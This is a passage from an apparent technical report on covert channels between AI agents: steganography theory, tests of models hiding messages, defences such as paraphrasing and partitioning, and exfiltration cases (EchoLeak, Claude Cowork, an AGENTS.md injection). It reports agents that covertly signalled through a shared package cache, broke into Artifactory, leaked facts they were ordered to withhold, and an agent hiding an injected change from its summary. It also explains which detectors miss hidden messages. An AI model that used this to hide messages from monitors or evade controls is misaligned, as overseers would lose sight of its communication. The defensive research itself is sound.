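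Cachin also shows that processing a text cannot increase the relative entropy, so a detector that reduces a text to a few statistics can lose evidence of a hidden message but cannot add any.

In practice, it is hard to know what ordinary text looks like. A string of encrypted data is perfectly secure under Cachin's definition if ordinary messages are random bits, but Cachin remarks that no warden would let prisoners send random bits. The problem is worse for language models. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting a sample of harmless model reasoning is circular, because someone would first have to know which reasoning contained hidden messages.

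### When a hidden message can be undetectable

Cachin's definition allows the warden unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proved that messages can be hidden from a warden with realistic computing power if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes they exist.

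The other assumptions in the 2009 journal version by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford are that the sender and receiver share a secret key and that the sender can draw samples of what an innocent person might plausibly send next. The result then holds even if the warden knows the method and how likely every ordinary message is, and chooses the hidden text.

Ordinary messages must also leave the sender some choice, because a sender can hide nothing in a format that allows only one message. Hopper and colleagues show that the probability of the most likely message limits how much a general-purpose scheme can hide. If that probability is one in eight, a warden who collects enough samples will eventually detect a sender who hides more than three bits per message.

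In 2002, nobody had a good way to draw samples of ordinary prose. Language models now provide one, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes later schemes that use them and have security proofs. But the sender needs control over how the model picks its words, which an agent working through file tools does not normally have. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) describes how an attacker could get that control by intercepting the output and running a copy of the model, or by compromising the software that serves the model. The theorem therefore applies more directly to a tampered system than to an agent acting alone.

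### What tests of language models have measured

Agents can also try to hide messages in their choice of words. In the incidents of 2026, they had little reason to, because nobody was reading their message boards closely. The evidence therefore comes from tests, and in most of these, researchers told the models to hide something.

In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues tested whether a model could hide a message in ordinary-looking text for another model to recover. Anwar and colleagues cite that work as evidence that models had only early steganographic abilities. They add that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse on more complex text.

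The success rate in such a test depends on two skills, hiding the message and reading it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, measured them separately. They gave three models an everyday task, such as offering travel advice, along with a private message and one of six rules for hiding it. Each model wrote 400 responses under each rule, for a total of 7,200, and then tried to recover the messages from its own responses. A conventional program that knew the message also searched each response for it. In 168 cases the program found a message that the model had failed to recover, so a test that checked only the model's answer would have missed these messages. The true number could be higher, because the program recognised only certain patterns.

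The models also hid messages in ways the rules had not specified. The program found 706 such responses, 675 of them from Gemini-3.5-Flash. The researchers added some of the search patterns after looking at the responses, so they call this finding exploratory. But when they ran the same search for unrelated messages in 1,500 texts, it found none.

The three models differed greatly in how many hidden messages they recovered. Tailor and colleagues gave them the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini-3.5-Flash. Gemini-3.5-Flash itself recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. On a different set of 72 texts, instructions on where to look raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 5 to 57. A reviewer using a different model from the agent's could therefore miss a message that another copy of the agent would read easily.

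High recovery rates do not always reflect accurate reading. When the researchers changed a single character of a hidden message, Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases and the altered version in only four. It was probably guessing a familiar word. Guessing can recover ordinary words but not a random encryption key, where every character matters. All three models are from their makers' smaller lines, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

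Agents can communicate covertly without being told to hide anything. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *DESPITE INSTRUCTIONS* that some pairs of agents passed on confidential facts even though the sender had orders to withhold them.

Another approach is to examine the model instead of its text. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) argues that a maliciously trained model can hide a lot of information while the usual statistics of its text stay within the range that ordinary training produces. In the study, probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity, recovered secrets much more accurately from the malicious models than from their base models. This method requires access to a model's internals, which most customers of hosted agents don't have.

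### Rewriting the text

A second language model can act as an active warden by paraphrasing whatever the agent writes. Paraphrasing should destroy a hidden message that depends on exact wording. The warden can rewrite everything, or only the text that a detector flags.

Dimgba and Williams compared the two using 104 responses from two small models. They made versions with messages hidden in three ways: in the model's choice of words as it wrote, in words substituted afterwards, and in invisible characters. Removing the invisible characters stopped every message hidden in them. The table shows what happened to the other two kinds of message when another small model rewrote the text.

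| When the defence rewrites | Messages in word choice stopped | Messages in substituted words stopped | Clean responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags the text | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flags the text | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting worked well, but the cautious detector almost never triggered it for substituted words. Given a clean response and one with a message hidden in word choice, the detector would rank them correctly about 99% of the time, compared with 73% for substituted words. The overall figure for all three kinds was 90%, so anyone who looked only at that would have missed the weakness on substituted words.

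The messages that got through carried only one to four bits per response, whereas the messages in word choice carried about one bit per token (a word or piece of a word). An attacker could send more by spreading a message over many responses. In a smaller test with 48 responses, an attacker who switched methods after a failure delivered 19 bits in the last round, compared with 10 for one who never switched. Most of that gain came from a few responses, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

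Adding random variation to the rewriting did not help. It left a substituted-word message intact in 10 of 312 rewrites, a slightly higher share than the 1 of 104 without it. When rewriting broke up a message hidden in word choice, the receiver sometimes still recovered a few bits, but about half of them were wrong, as they would be from guessing.

These results cover only the methods the researchers chose, and Anwar and colleagues note that other methods can survive paraphrasing. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that when senders do not share a secret key, the number of errors a defender needs to break the channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. A text 100 times as long would therefore need at most about ten times as many errors, so spreading a message over more text can make it easier to destroy.

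Under the sensitive setting, the defence rewrote about a third of the clean responses. Nearly all text is clean in most deployments, so most of what the defence rewrites would contain no hidden message. Dimgba and Williams had a model check whether rewriting preserved the meaning, but they warn that a high similarity score does not show that every fact or instruction was preserved. That risk may be acceptable for a chat reply, but it is a serious problem for a contract or a medical summary.

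### Why code and data files are harder to rewrite

A warden who may change more of a message can destroy more of the information hidden in it. Hopper and colleagues model this limit as a list of permitted replacements for each message. If one replacement is permitted for every message the sender might send, the warden can always substitute it and block all hidden information. They prove that if no such replacement exists, a hidden message can survive, provided the sender and receiver share a key and a way to sample ordinary messages. They call their construction most likely impractical, but it shows that rewriting within fixed limits cannot be relied on to stop every hidden message.

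The warden has much less freedom to rewrite code than prose, where many sentences can express the same point. A formatting tool can standardise a program's layout, but it leaves many of the author's other choices in place, and changing those can change what the program does. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, so someone would have to test the rewritten program again, and tests cover only some of its behaviour. A developer would also have to review code that neither they nor the agent wrote.

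Hidden messages can be even harder to remove from data files. A program can safely put a table's fields into a standard order, but changing a measurement makes it wrong. Rounding the values leaves less room for a message but makes the data less precise. In 1998, Anderson and Petitcolas listed computer code among the possible covers for hidden messages, but Dimgba and Williams tested only written answers to questions, so their success rates do not carry over to a repository of code.

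### Restricting the output format

A fixed format limits how much information an agent can send, whether or not anyone can detect a hidden message. Lampson proposed this remedy for leaks through the bill. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among 16 categories carries at most four bits, because log₂ 16 = 4. The limit holds however the agent encodes its message, provided it controls nothing else that the receiver can observe.

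However, an agent that sorted 128 documents into 16 categories could send up to four bits per document, or 512 bits in total, the size of the encryption key in Millen's example. To do so, it would have to put many documents into the wrong category, and a reviewer who checked some of them against known answers would notice. This check works only for questions with a clear right answer. Even a single bit can do serious damage if the sender chooses it well. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) calls this problem strategic confinement.

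Fixed formats also remove much of what makes agents useful, since an agent limited to categories cannot explain its answer or write a program. These formats suit narrow steps that involve both confidential data and a less trusted reader, such as deciding whether an invoice needs a person's attention.

### Comparing what two readers gain from a text

Anwar and colleagues propose looking for hidden messages through their effects. If a text contains something that only its intended receiver can read, it should help that receiver more than it helps a trusted reader of similar ability. The analyst gives both readers the same task, with and without the text, and calculates

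*gain = score with the text − score without it*

*gap = receiver's gain − trusted reader's gain*

The hidden share is the gap divided by the receiver's gain, and it measures how much of the useful information the trusted reader could not use. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to use code words while keeping track of a series of coin flips. The text raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the accuracy of a reader that knew part of the code by 37 points, so the gap was 15 points and the hidden share was about 29%. For a reader that knew none of the code, the hidden share was 92%.

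In principle, this test can reveal even a message that is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition, because it examines what the receiver does instead of how the text looks. It also leaves the text unchanged, so the text stays just as useful. However, it takes more computing, because the analyst must run two models with and without each text and sample repeatedly to get a reliable average.

The result depends heavily on the trusted reader. A weaker model sometimes gained more from a plain text than the receiver did because it had more to learn. This produced a negative gap that could mask a hidden message. In another experiment, the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write in a cipher. Readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because they shared more of the receiver's tendencies. As in the comparison by Tailor and colleagues, models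 seem to be better at reading hidden messages from closely related models.

The choice of task matters as much. The researchers disguised the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the problem, but large when it was to find remarks about being tested. An analyst who doesn't know what an agent might be leaking could easily choose the wrong task.

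A text with a gap of zero can still be unsafe to release. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality. The tone helped the trusted reader predict the loan decision at least as much as it helped the receiver, so there was no positive gap. If a policy required nationality to be kept secret, the summaries could still have leaked it.

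Anthropic has used paraphrasing for a similar test of whether a model's reasoning contains a code. It trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then checks whether the first performs better. Anwar and colleagues argue that either result is hard to interpret. The test would miss a code that survived the paraphrase or that the base model failed to learn. A paraphrase that dropped a legitimate step could produce a difference even if there was no code.

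To compare how two readers respond to a text, an analyst must intercept it, show it to both, and safely observe its effects within the time of the test. This is feasible when an agent leaves a note for a later run of itself, because the analyst can start that run in a sandbox. It is much harder when the receiver is an outsider, because the analyst rarely has the outsider's key or knows what the outsider would do with the message.

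## Removing shared resources and narrowing what remains

A designer can remove the resource that a covert channel's sender and receiver share, or keep it and reduce how much information gets through. Removal is better because it works regardless of the channel's speed or the sender's skill. But some resources are too expensive to duplicate, and others exist only to be shared.

### Giving each party its own share

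A static partition gives each party a fixed share of a resource and never lends one party's share to another. If two agents each have half of a 100 GB disk, neither can tell how full the other's half is or make the other's next save fail. Quotas have the same effect only if they add up to no more than the disk holds. Ten agents with 20 GB quotas on the same 100 GB disk would still share its free space.

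Partitions waste capacity, because one agent can run out of space while the other's half is nearly empty. Proctor and Neumann describe the same problem with processor time. Each secrecy level gets fixed time slots, and the processor sits idle whenever a level has nothing to run in its slot. Gligor warns that partitioning memory or the system's internal tables can slow a machine significantly.

Partitioning names adds much less overhead. If each agent has its own name space, two agents can both create a file called "results" without either learning that the other has used the name. Gligor reports that designers could divide the names of Unix System V's communication objects by secrecy level without a significant slowdown. Linux containers normally have separate file paths and process numbers but may still share disk space.

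Private copies prevent leaks through locks, as in Lampson's fix for the interlock. Proctor and Neumann describe an alternative that needs no copy. The reader takes no lock, so the writer cannot detect the read. Afterwards, the reader checks whether the file changed during the read and starts again if it did. However, a reader may never finish a long file that changes often.

Containers can make private copies take less space by sharing a read-only set of files and storing only each container's changes separately. This stops one agent from seeing another's edits, but both still read the same underlying files, so the page-cache channels that Gruss and colleagues measured can remain.

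A fresh sandbox for each run separates an agent from its later runs. Deleting the old sandbox removes its files, their metadata and any locks, but it also destroys unfinished work and means reinstalling software. The agent must also lose access to anything that remains after the sandbox is deleted, such as a hosted memory store.

Some hardware, such as the bus that connects several processors to memory, cannot be divided between users, but the operating system can control when each user has access to it. In Gligor's example, programs may run at the same time only if they have the same secrecy level. If every waiting program has a different level, all the processors but one sit idle. Gligor suggests that administrators could turn this restriction on only when they need it.

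### What would have worked at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents already had separate sandboxes when they passed messages through the package cache. The table applies each remedy to the directory names that carried the July messages. The first two entries describe what happened, and the rest are inferences from how the cache worked.

| Remedy | Effect on the message board | What the agents would still share |
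|---|---|---|
| Separate sandboxes | None | The whole cache |
| Wiping the cache | Agents had a new board within about a day of restarting | The whole cache |
| A fixed amount of storage per agent | None, because other agents could still list the names | The whole cache |
| Separate name spaces in one Artifactory | Removes it while Artifactory enforces the separation | The service's speed, and its administrator account |
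| A read-only store filled in advance | Removes it while the store stays read-only | The service's speed |
| A separate Artifactory for each agent | Removes it | Any server or disk behind the separate copies |

Separate name spaces would have depended on Artifactory, which the agents were able to break into. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first gained administrator access to it on 26 June, almost two weeks before the July board began. An agent with that access could probably have removed the separation. If each agent had had its own instance, breaking into one would not have exposed the names stored in the others, provided the network also kept the instances apart.

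Running separate instances takes more storage, downloads and administration. Suppose 10,000 agents each need the same 2 GB of packages. One shared cache downloads 2 GB from outside, while 10,000 empty caches download 20 TB. Putting the common packages into every sandbox beforehand avoids most of these downloads, but someone has to predict what the agents will need. If the separate caches fetch everything through a second, shared cache, the designer has to analyse that cache too.

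An organisation can save money by running one instance for each group of agents that may communicate. This would suit a company that only has to keep its clients apart. It would not have helped OpenAI, which wanted to isolate agents within a single test.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services those sandboxes can reach. OpenAI says its response to the incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". That response included pausing some training and a lot of other security work, so the overall cost gives little indication of how much separate caches would cost.

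### Random identifiers

When a resource has to stay shared, the designer can make it less informative. The process-number channel is the easiest example. Unix gives each new process a number, traditionally one higher than the last. A receiver can start two processes and check whether their numbers are consecutive. If they aren't, another process started in between, so the receiver learns which bit the sender chose. According to Gligor, this channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems.

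If the system picks unused process numbers at random instead, a gap between two numbers no longer shows that anything happened in between. Gligor expects this to cut the channel's rate to a negligible level with a negligible slowdown, and recommends the same approach for other identifiers that the system assigns. Random selection works less well when there are few numbers to choose from, and the designer may then also have to slow down the calls that report process numbers.

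### Delays on error returns

Delays are a suitable defense against resource-exhaustion channels. The system can wait before reporting that a table or disk is full, which barely slows ordinary programs because they rarely trigger these errors, while a program using the channel triggers them constantly. Gligor advises against delays in event-count channels, such as one based on the number of free disk blocks, because ordinary programs use the delayed operations all the time.

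The inode table channel shows how much a delay can achieve. Without one, Gligor's timings gave a capacity of 47.6 bits per second. In that example, the receiver gets an error for every 1 and no error for a 0. Adding a one-second delay to the error therefore adds 1,000 milliseconds to both ways of sending a 1:

*(1 − x^(−1018))(1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−1048.4)*

The largest solution gives a capacity of about 4.2 bits per second, less than a tenth of the original. The simple formula, which assumes equal numbers of 0s and 1s, gives 1.9 bits per second. A sender would reach the higher rate by using a 1 only about once in every twenty signals. A designer who chose the delay with the simple formula would leave the channel more than twice as fast as intended.

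The delay also has to go in the right places. Gligor lists five Unix calls that use one variable of the inode, and some of them reach it by more than one path through the code. A delay in a low-level routine that they all share covers every path, but it has to be long enough for the fastest call, so it slows the others more than necessary. A delay placed higher up can have a different value for each call, but the call that creates a file returns the same error whether the table of open files or the inode table is full, so the code at that level cannot determine which delay to apply. Gligor recommends letting administrators adjust the delays, so that they can set a different value for a faster computer and measure the effect on performance.

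### Noise and fuzzy time

A designer can also run extra processes that change the shared attribute at random to interfere with the channel. Gligor estimates that this reduces the channel's bandwidth by at most about 75%, so a channel that carried 100 bits per second would still carry about 25. The extra processes also use up computing time.

Proctor and Neumann argue that noise only delays a leak. They consider a channel that delivers one bit about every 17 minutes, with a quarter of the bits wrong. Errors at that rate remove 81% of the channel's capacity. But if the sender keeps repeating the answer to a yes-or-no question, the receiver can be 99% sure of it after about five hours.

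Timing channels require a different kind of noise. Hu, at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed "fuzzy time" for the VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines on one computer. Fuzzy time makes every clock available to a program inaccurate. The kernel has to treat many events as clocks, because a program can measure time by counting anything that happens regularly, including completed disk requests.

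In *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, Gray explains how fuzzy time affects a channel between two processors that share a memory bus. In each millisecond, the sender either floods the bus with requests or leaves it alone, and the receiver measures how quickly its own requests finish. Without fuzzy time, the channel can carry 1,000 bits per second.

With fuzzy time, the kernel holds back interrupts and incoming data until the next tick of a clock that ticks at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver can take only about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own random clock, so the sender also doesn't know when the receiver takes a reading.

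Fuzzy time used 5 to 6% of the processor's capacity in benchmarks. Gray points out that this figure measures how much work the machine completed, not how long a user waited for each answer. The kernel delays every disk request on the way out and again on the way back, which could matter for a database. Programs also lose access to accurate time, so fuzzy time may be unacceptable for real-time systems.

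Hu reported that the bus channel carried less than ten bits per second with fuzzy time in use. The team measured the speed of a program it had written to use the channel, so the result shows only what that program could do. Gray tried to calculate the channel's capacity and found the problem intractable, because even in a tenth of a second a sender can choose among 2^100 sequences of signals. Trostle (1993) modelled an operating system with fuzzy time and the same 20-millisecond average, and the model predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Ten bits per second is therefore not a safe upper limit for a system that uses fuzzy time. Trostle suggested redesigning the scheduler, among other countermeasures.

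Gray proposed a method whose effect is easier to calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit puts the bus into either a secure mode or its normal, faster mode. The designer balances speed against leakage by setting how often each mode occurs. Keeping the bus in secure mode all the time closes the channel.

On newer machines, a program may have a much finer clock. x86 processors, for example, count their own cycles, and programs can read the count. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) takes up the idea of fuzzy time for Xen, which runs virtual machines on these processors. An agent that runs code may have a good reason to read the counter, such as checking whether a change made a program faster.

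### The NRL Pump

Policies like Bell-LaPadula allow information to move from a less secret system to a more secret one, but not the other way. For reliable delivery, though, the more secret system has to acknowledge each message, and a program there can leak information by answering quickly or slowly. Proctor and Neumann note that leaving out the acknowledgements closes this channel but makes delivery unreliable. The alternative is to reserve enough room on the secret side for every possible message, which wastes a lot of space.

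Kang and Moskowitz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), designed the Pump in 1993 as a compromise. It is a trusted buffer between the two systems. It stores each message from the low side and passes it on when the high side is ready. It acknowledges the message to the low side after a random delay. The delay's average length follows the average time the high side took to accept recent messages, so the low side slows down when the high side is busy and the buffer doesn't overflow.

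The averaging hides individual responses. Suppose the Pump averages the last 30 response times, each about one second, and a program on the high side delays one response by an extra second. The average delay rises by a thirtieth of a second. If the standard deviation of the random delays is about equal to their average, as in an exponential distribution, an estimate of that average from 30 acknowledgements will typically be off by about 0.18 seconds. This error is more than five times the increase, so the low side is unlikely to detect it.

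The high side can still send a slow signal by delaying many responses in a row. Averaging over more responses slows the signal further, but the Pump then takes longer to adjust when the high side really is busy.

A Pump could pass search results from an agent that searches the web to another that reads confidential files, while letting the second agent send almost nothing back. The Pump would not remove malicious instructions from those results, so the second agent would still need protection from prompt injection.

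### Normalised metadata

File metadata can carry messages even when the receiver has no other use for it. Software developers already have tools for removing variation in metadata because of reproducible builds, a practice in which anyone who compiles the same source code should get exactly the same file. This lets them check that a published program comes from its published source. Timestamps and the order of files in an archive often make two builds differ, so build tools can set every time to an agreed value, sort the files by name, and replace the owner and permissions with standard ones.

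The same steps close several storage channels when an agent hands over a set of files. Setting all the timestamps to one value removes the six bytes per file that Neuner and colleagues could hide in NTFS timestamps. Sorting the files into a fixed order removes any information the agent could encode in their order. For 100 files, there are 100! possible orders, which can encode log₂ 100!, or about 525 bits, slightly more than the encryption key in Millen's example.

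Some programs need the real timestamps, so it is better to normalise them on a copy of the files as it leaves the sandbox than on the agent's working files. This leaves the names, sizes and contents of the files, which the agent still chooses. A reproducible build shows that the compiler added nothing to the program, but the source code may still contain a hidden message.

Deterministic containers also control the information a program receives while it runs. DetTrace, a system from 2020, intercepts a program's requests to Linux so that its results depend only on the files it started with. It hides differences in, for example, the time and the order of file listings. Software builds took about 3.5 times as long on average because they make many requests to Linux, while a scientific program that mostly did calculations slowed by less than 2%. This approach suits an agent's build and test commands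 better than the agent itself, since the language model's replies and the web pages the agent reads come from outside the container.

### Batching, padding and templates

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system in which agents cannot open files or network connections directly. An agent declares in advance what it needs and then requests particular operations, such as reading a named document. The design includes four measures against covert channels:

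- A control layer collects external requests and releases them in fixed time windows.
- A gateway sends output in blocks of one size and fills any unused space with random data.
- Sensitive outputs have to follow a fixed template.
- The system limits how often an agent can make requests and how much it can send.

Batching hides the exact time of a request and padding hides the exact length of an output, but an observer can still see whether the agent made a request and how many blocks it sent. An agent that can send between zero and seven blocks in each ten-second window has eight choices, so it can convey three bits per window, or 0.3 bits per second. Always sending seven blocks would remove this channel, but most of the traffic might then be padding. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also choose between several acceptable summaries or wordings, which neither batching nor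 padding affects.

Waiting for the next window slows the agent. With ten-second windows, a request made at a random moment waits five seconds on average, so 100 requests in a row would add about eight minutes. Existing Linux programs would also need changes to run inside the agent's environment. The design is conceptual, and Zhao and colleagues report no measured leak rates or delays.

The table compares the evidence for the ways of narrowing a channel.

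| Remedy | Effect | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random process numbers (Gligor) | From 10–500 bits/s to a negligible rate | Negligible | Gligor's assessment |
| Delays on errors (Gligor) | From 47.6 to 4.2 bits/s with a one-second delay | Little in normal use | Calculated from measured times |
| Extra processes (Gligor) | Up to about 75% less | Slows the system | Analysis of typical channels |
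| Fuzzy time (Hu) | From 1,000 to under 10 bits/s in one test | 5–6% of processor capacity | Measured, but the true capacity is unknown |
| NRL Pump | Hides individual response times | Delayed acknowledgements | The example above is only a calculation |
| Deterministic containers | Same starting files give the same results | Builds take about 3.5 times as long | Measured for reproducibility, not for covert channels |
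| Batching and padding (Zhao and colleagues) | Unknown | Added waiting | Proposed only |

### Whether sharing is worth the leak

The usual objection to removing shared resources is that sharing makes computers efficient, because a shared processor, disk or cache goes to whoever needs it at the moment. Proctor and Neumann accept this, but point out that the same flexibility creates the covert channel, since each user can notice how much the others are taking. They consider two ways to share more efficiently than static partitions allow.

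In delayed allocation, a low secrecy level lends its unused resources to higher levels and can reclaim them at any time. The system must take just as long to give the low level free resources as ones it has lent out, or a process at that level could tell which it was getting. This works only when one level is above the other. Agents for two competing clients aren't ranked this way, so neither could safely borrow from the other.

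In manual allocation, the system changes the shares only in response to information that untrusted software cannot influence, such as how many people have logged in at each level. The operator of an agent service could base each client's share on the number of jobs the client's staff had submitted. The count would have to exclude helper agents that an agent had started by itself, because the agent could otherwise signal by starting more of them.

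Proctor and Neumann doubted that anyone could apply these methods to every resource in a practical general-purpose operating system. A system might partition every resource statically, but one large shared processor would then be hardly more efficient than several small ones. They concluded in 1992 that each security level should have its own processors, which were rapidly getting cheaper. The levels would share only simpler devices, including a disk drive that followed a fixed schedule. They weren't certain that such a drive was possible, because nobody had tried to build one.

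Gligor's guide, published a year later, recommends choosing a remedy for each channel separately. Some partitions, such as separating the names of communication objects, have almost no downside, while others would slow down legitimate work to stop a leak that hardly matters. This is a good argument for keeping some shared resources, but it assumes the analyst has found every channel and estimated its rate correctly. Using separate hardware depends much less on that analysis.

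Multicians suggests controlling the programs instead of the resources. Closing the processor channel on Multics would have meant reserving processor time for each level and letting unused time go to waste. The system could instead refuse to run a program on secret data until someone had checked that it contained no Trojan horse. This is a weak defense for AI agents, because an agent can write a new program while it works or follow instructions from a file that nobody has checked.

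Later research on seL4 partly supports both sides. An experimental version of the kernel separates programs' use of processor caches and other hardware, with small to negligible slowdowns. That suggests isolation on a shared processor can reduce performance less than Proctor and Neumann expected. But every processor the developers examined had some internal state that software could not partition, so some timing channels stayed open.

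Proctor and Neumann also answered the objection that an organisation with hundreds of levels cannot buy a set of computers for each. It can put several levels on the same processors if everyone who may see one of them may see the others, because a leak between them then reveals nothing forbidden. An agent service could follow the same rule by giving each client its own machines. One client's agents could share a package cache and a disk if the policy lets them communicate, and would need stricter separation only where it doesn't. Separate virtual machines may not be enough, since Jiang and Wang's disk channel also worked between virtual machines on the same drive.

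## Restricting where an agent's data can go

Running each client's agents on separate machines stops them from signalling to another client's agents. However, an agent that is allowed to send email, request web pages or upload files can still leak data through those channels. Other controls have to govern what it reads, what it sends and who receives it.

### How file access becomes exfiltration

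Outsiders can influence an agent through prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the text of any document it reads as a single input, so it can mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction. The attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a shared file. Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file is enough.

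Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Suppose an agent can open a folder of contracts, read a supplier's web page and send email. The page contains a hidden instruction to email the contracts to a stranger. The theft fails if the agent cannot open the contracts, never reads the page, or cannot send data out of its sandbox.

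Each of these restrictions has a drawback. An administrator can keep Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels, but then Copilot cannot help with those files. Keeping out untrusted text is harder, because such text includes incoming email, downloaded software and much of the web. It also stops only attacks from outside, and OpenAI's agents started their message boards without an attacker's help. Blocking the output works regardless of why the agent is sending data.

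Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The employee ran it in Claude Code. One step was to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a defence that looks for instructions in untrusted documents would not have detected it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on access to the credentials would have worked.

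The three conditions can also be spread across separate runs. An agent with no network access could save a summary of the contracts in shared memory, and a later run that browses the web could load it. An analyst therefore has to check for all three conditions across every run that shares storage.

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. Anthropic reports that in one test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that easily got past a dozen defences that only lower the odds that an attack succeeds. An attacker who can send many emails gets many attempts, so a deployment also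 needs controls that still work when the model is fooled.

### EchoLeak and Claude Cowork

In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, later named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker with no account on the victim's system could steal data by sending a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw put at risk anything in Copilot's context, meaning the material it was processing, and the victim did not have to do anything in particular.

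The attack sent the data out inside a web address. When a browser requests an address, it sends the full address to the site's owner, including any text added to the end. If the address belongs to an image, the browser may request it as soon as the page appears, so this type of attack does not always need a click.

Microsoft finished patching the flaw in May 2025. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its own systems, so customers did not have to act. The attack had got past both a classifier for malicious instructions and a filter for links. Microsoft describes taking a more reliable approach after an earlier report of data leaking through images. It blocked that route regardless of what instruction triggered the leak, then did the same for certain untrusted links.

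The second case involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which works on a folder the user selects. Its code runs in a virtual machine that can reach only approved internet domains. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that an attacker could steal files from that folder.

One of the approved domains was Anthropic's own, which Cowork needs to function. A malicious file in the folder caused Claude to upload other files to that domain, but into the attacker's account instead of the user's. The network control allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain. Anthropic fixed this by adding a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with that machine's session token. PromptArmor says the underlying flaw was known but unfixed when Cowork came out.

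### Files that carry instructions inward

Many coding agents look for and trust a file called AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for working on a project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team added a malicious software library to a small project. When the coding agent Codex built the project, the library wrote its own AGENTS.md. The user had asked only to change a greeting, but Codex instead added a five-minute delay to the program and, as the file instructed, left the delay out of its summary.

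The agent had no internet access during this test, and the attack did not need any. Controls on outgoing data would have had nothing to block, because the harm was in the code that the agent returned to its user.

OpenAI decided in August 2025 not to change Codex, arguing that a malicious library can already run code, so the instruction file adds little risk. NVIDIA calls this fair but points out that the library can now also redirect the agent and have it hide the result from reviewers. Its advice includes pinning each library to an exact version, restricting who can write to instruction files and setting alerts for unexpected changes.

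Settings files can have a similar effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that allowed a project's contents to affect Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command that ran at startup. Claude Code now processes such files only after the user consents.

Anthropic expects the same problem with agents' memory, because an agent rereads any instruction that gets into a memory file every time it loads the file. An analyst should list every file that an agent reads automatically and check who can write to it. If agents cannot write to these files, they also lose one way to leave messages for later runs.

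### Why an approved destination can still leak

An allow-list names the destinations an agent may contact and blocks all others. It is simple to enforce from outside the sandbox, and it stops data from going straight to a server the attacker has just set up. But it usually works by domain, and one domain can serve millions of people. After the Cowork case, Anthropic stopped treating an allow-list as a filter on destinations and began treating each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function the domain offers. Approving a code-hosting site so that an agent can download software may also let the agent publish files there.

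Redirects are another weakness of domain allowlists. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first domain can miss where the request ends up. Short allowlists also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web. If an agent requests an address in this record, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

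This check covers only data in the address itself and does not establish whether the page is trustworthy. An agent can also leak information by choosing which public address to request. Picking one of 1,024 pages conveys up to ten bits to someone who can see the requests to all of them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, which would slow this kind of leak but not stop it. The security blog also warns that OpenAI developers unaware of the check may leave it out of new features.

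| What the control checks | What it stops | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
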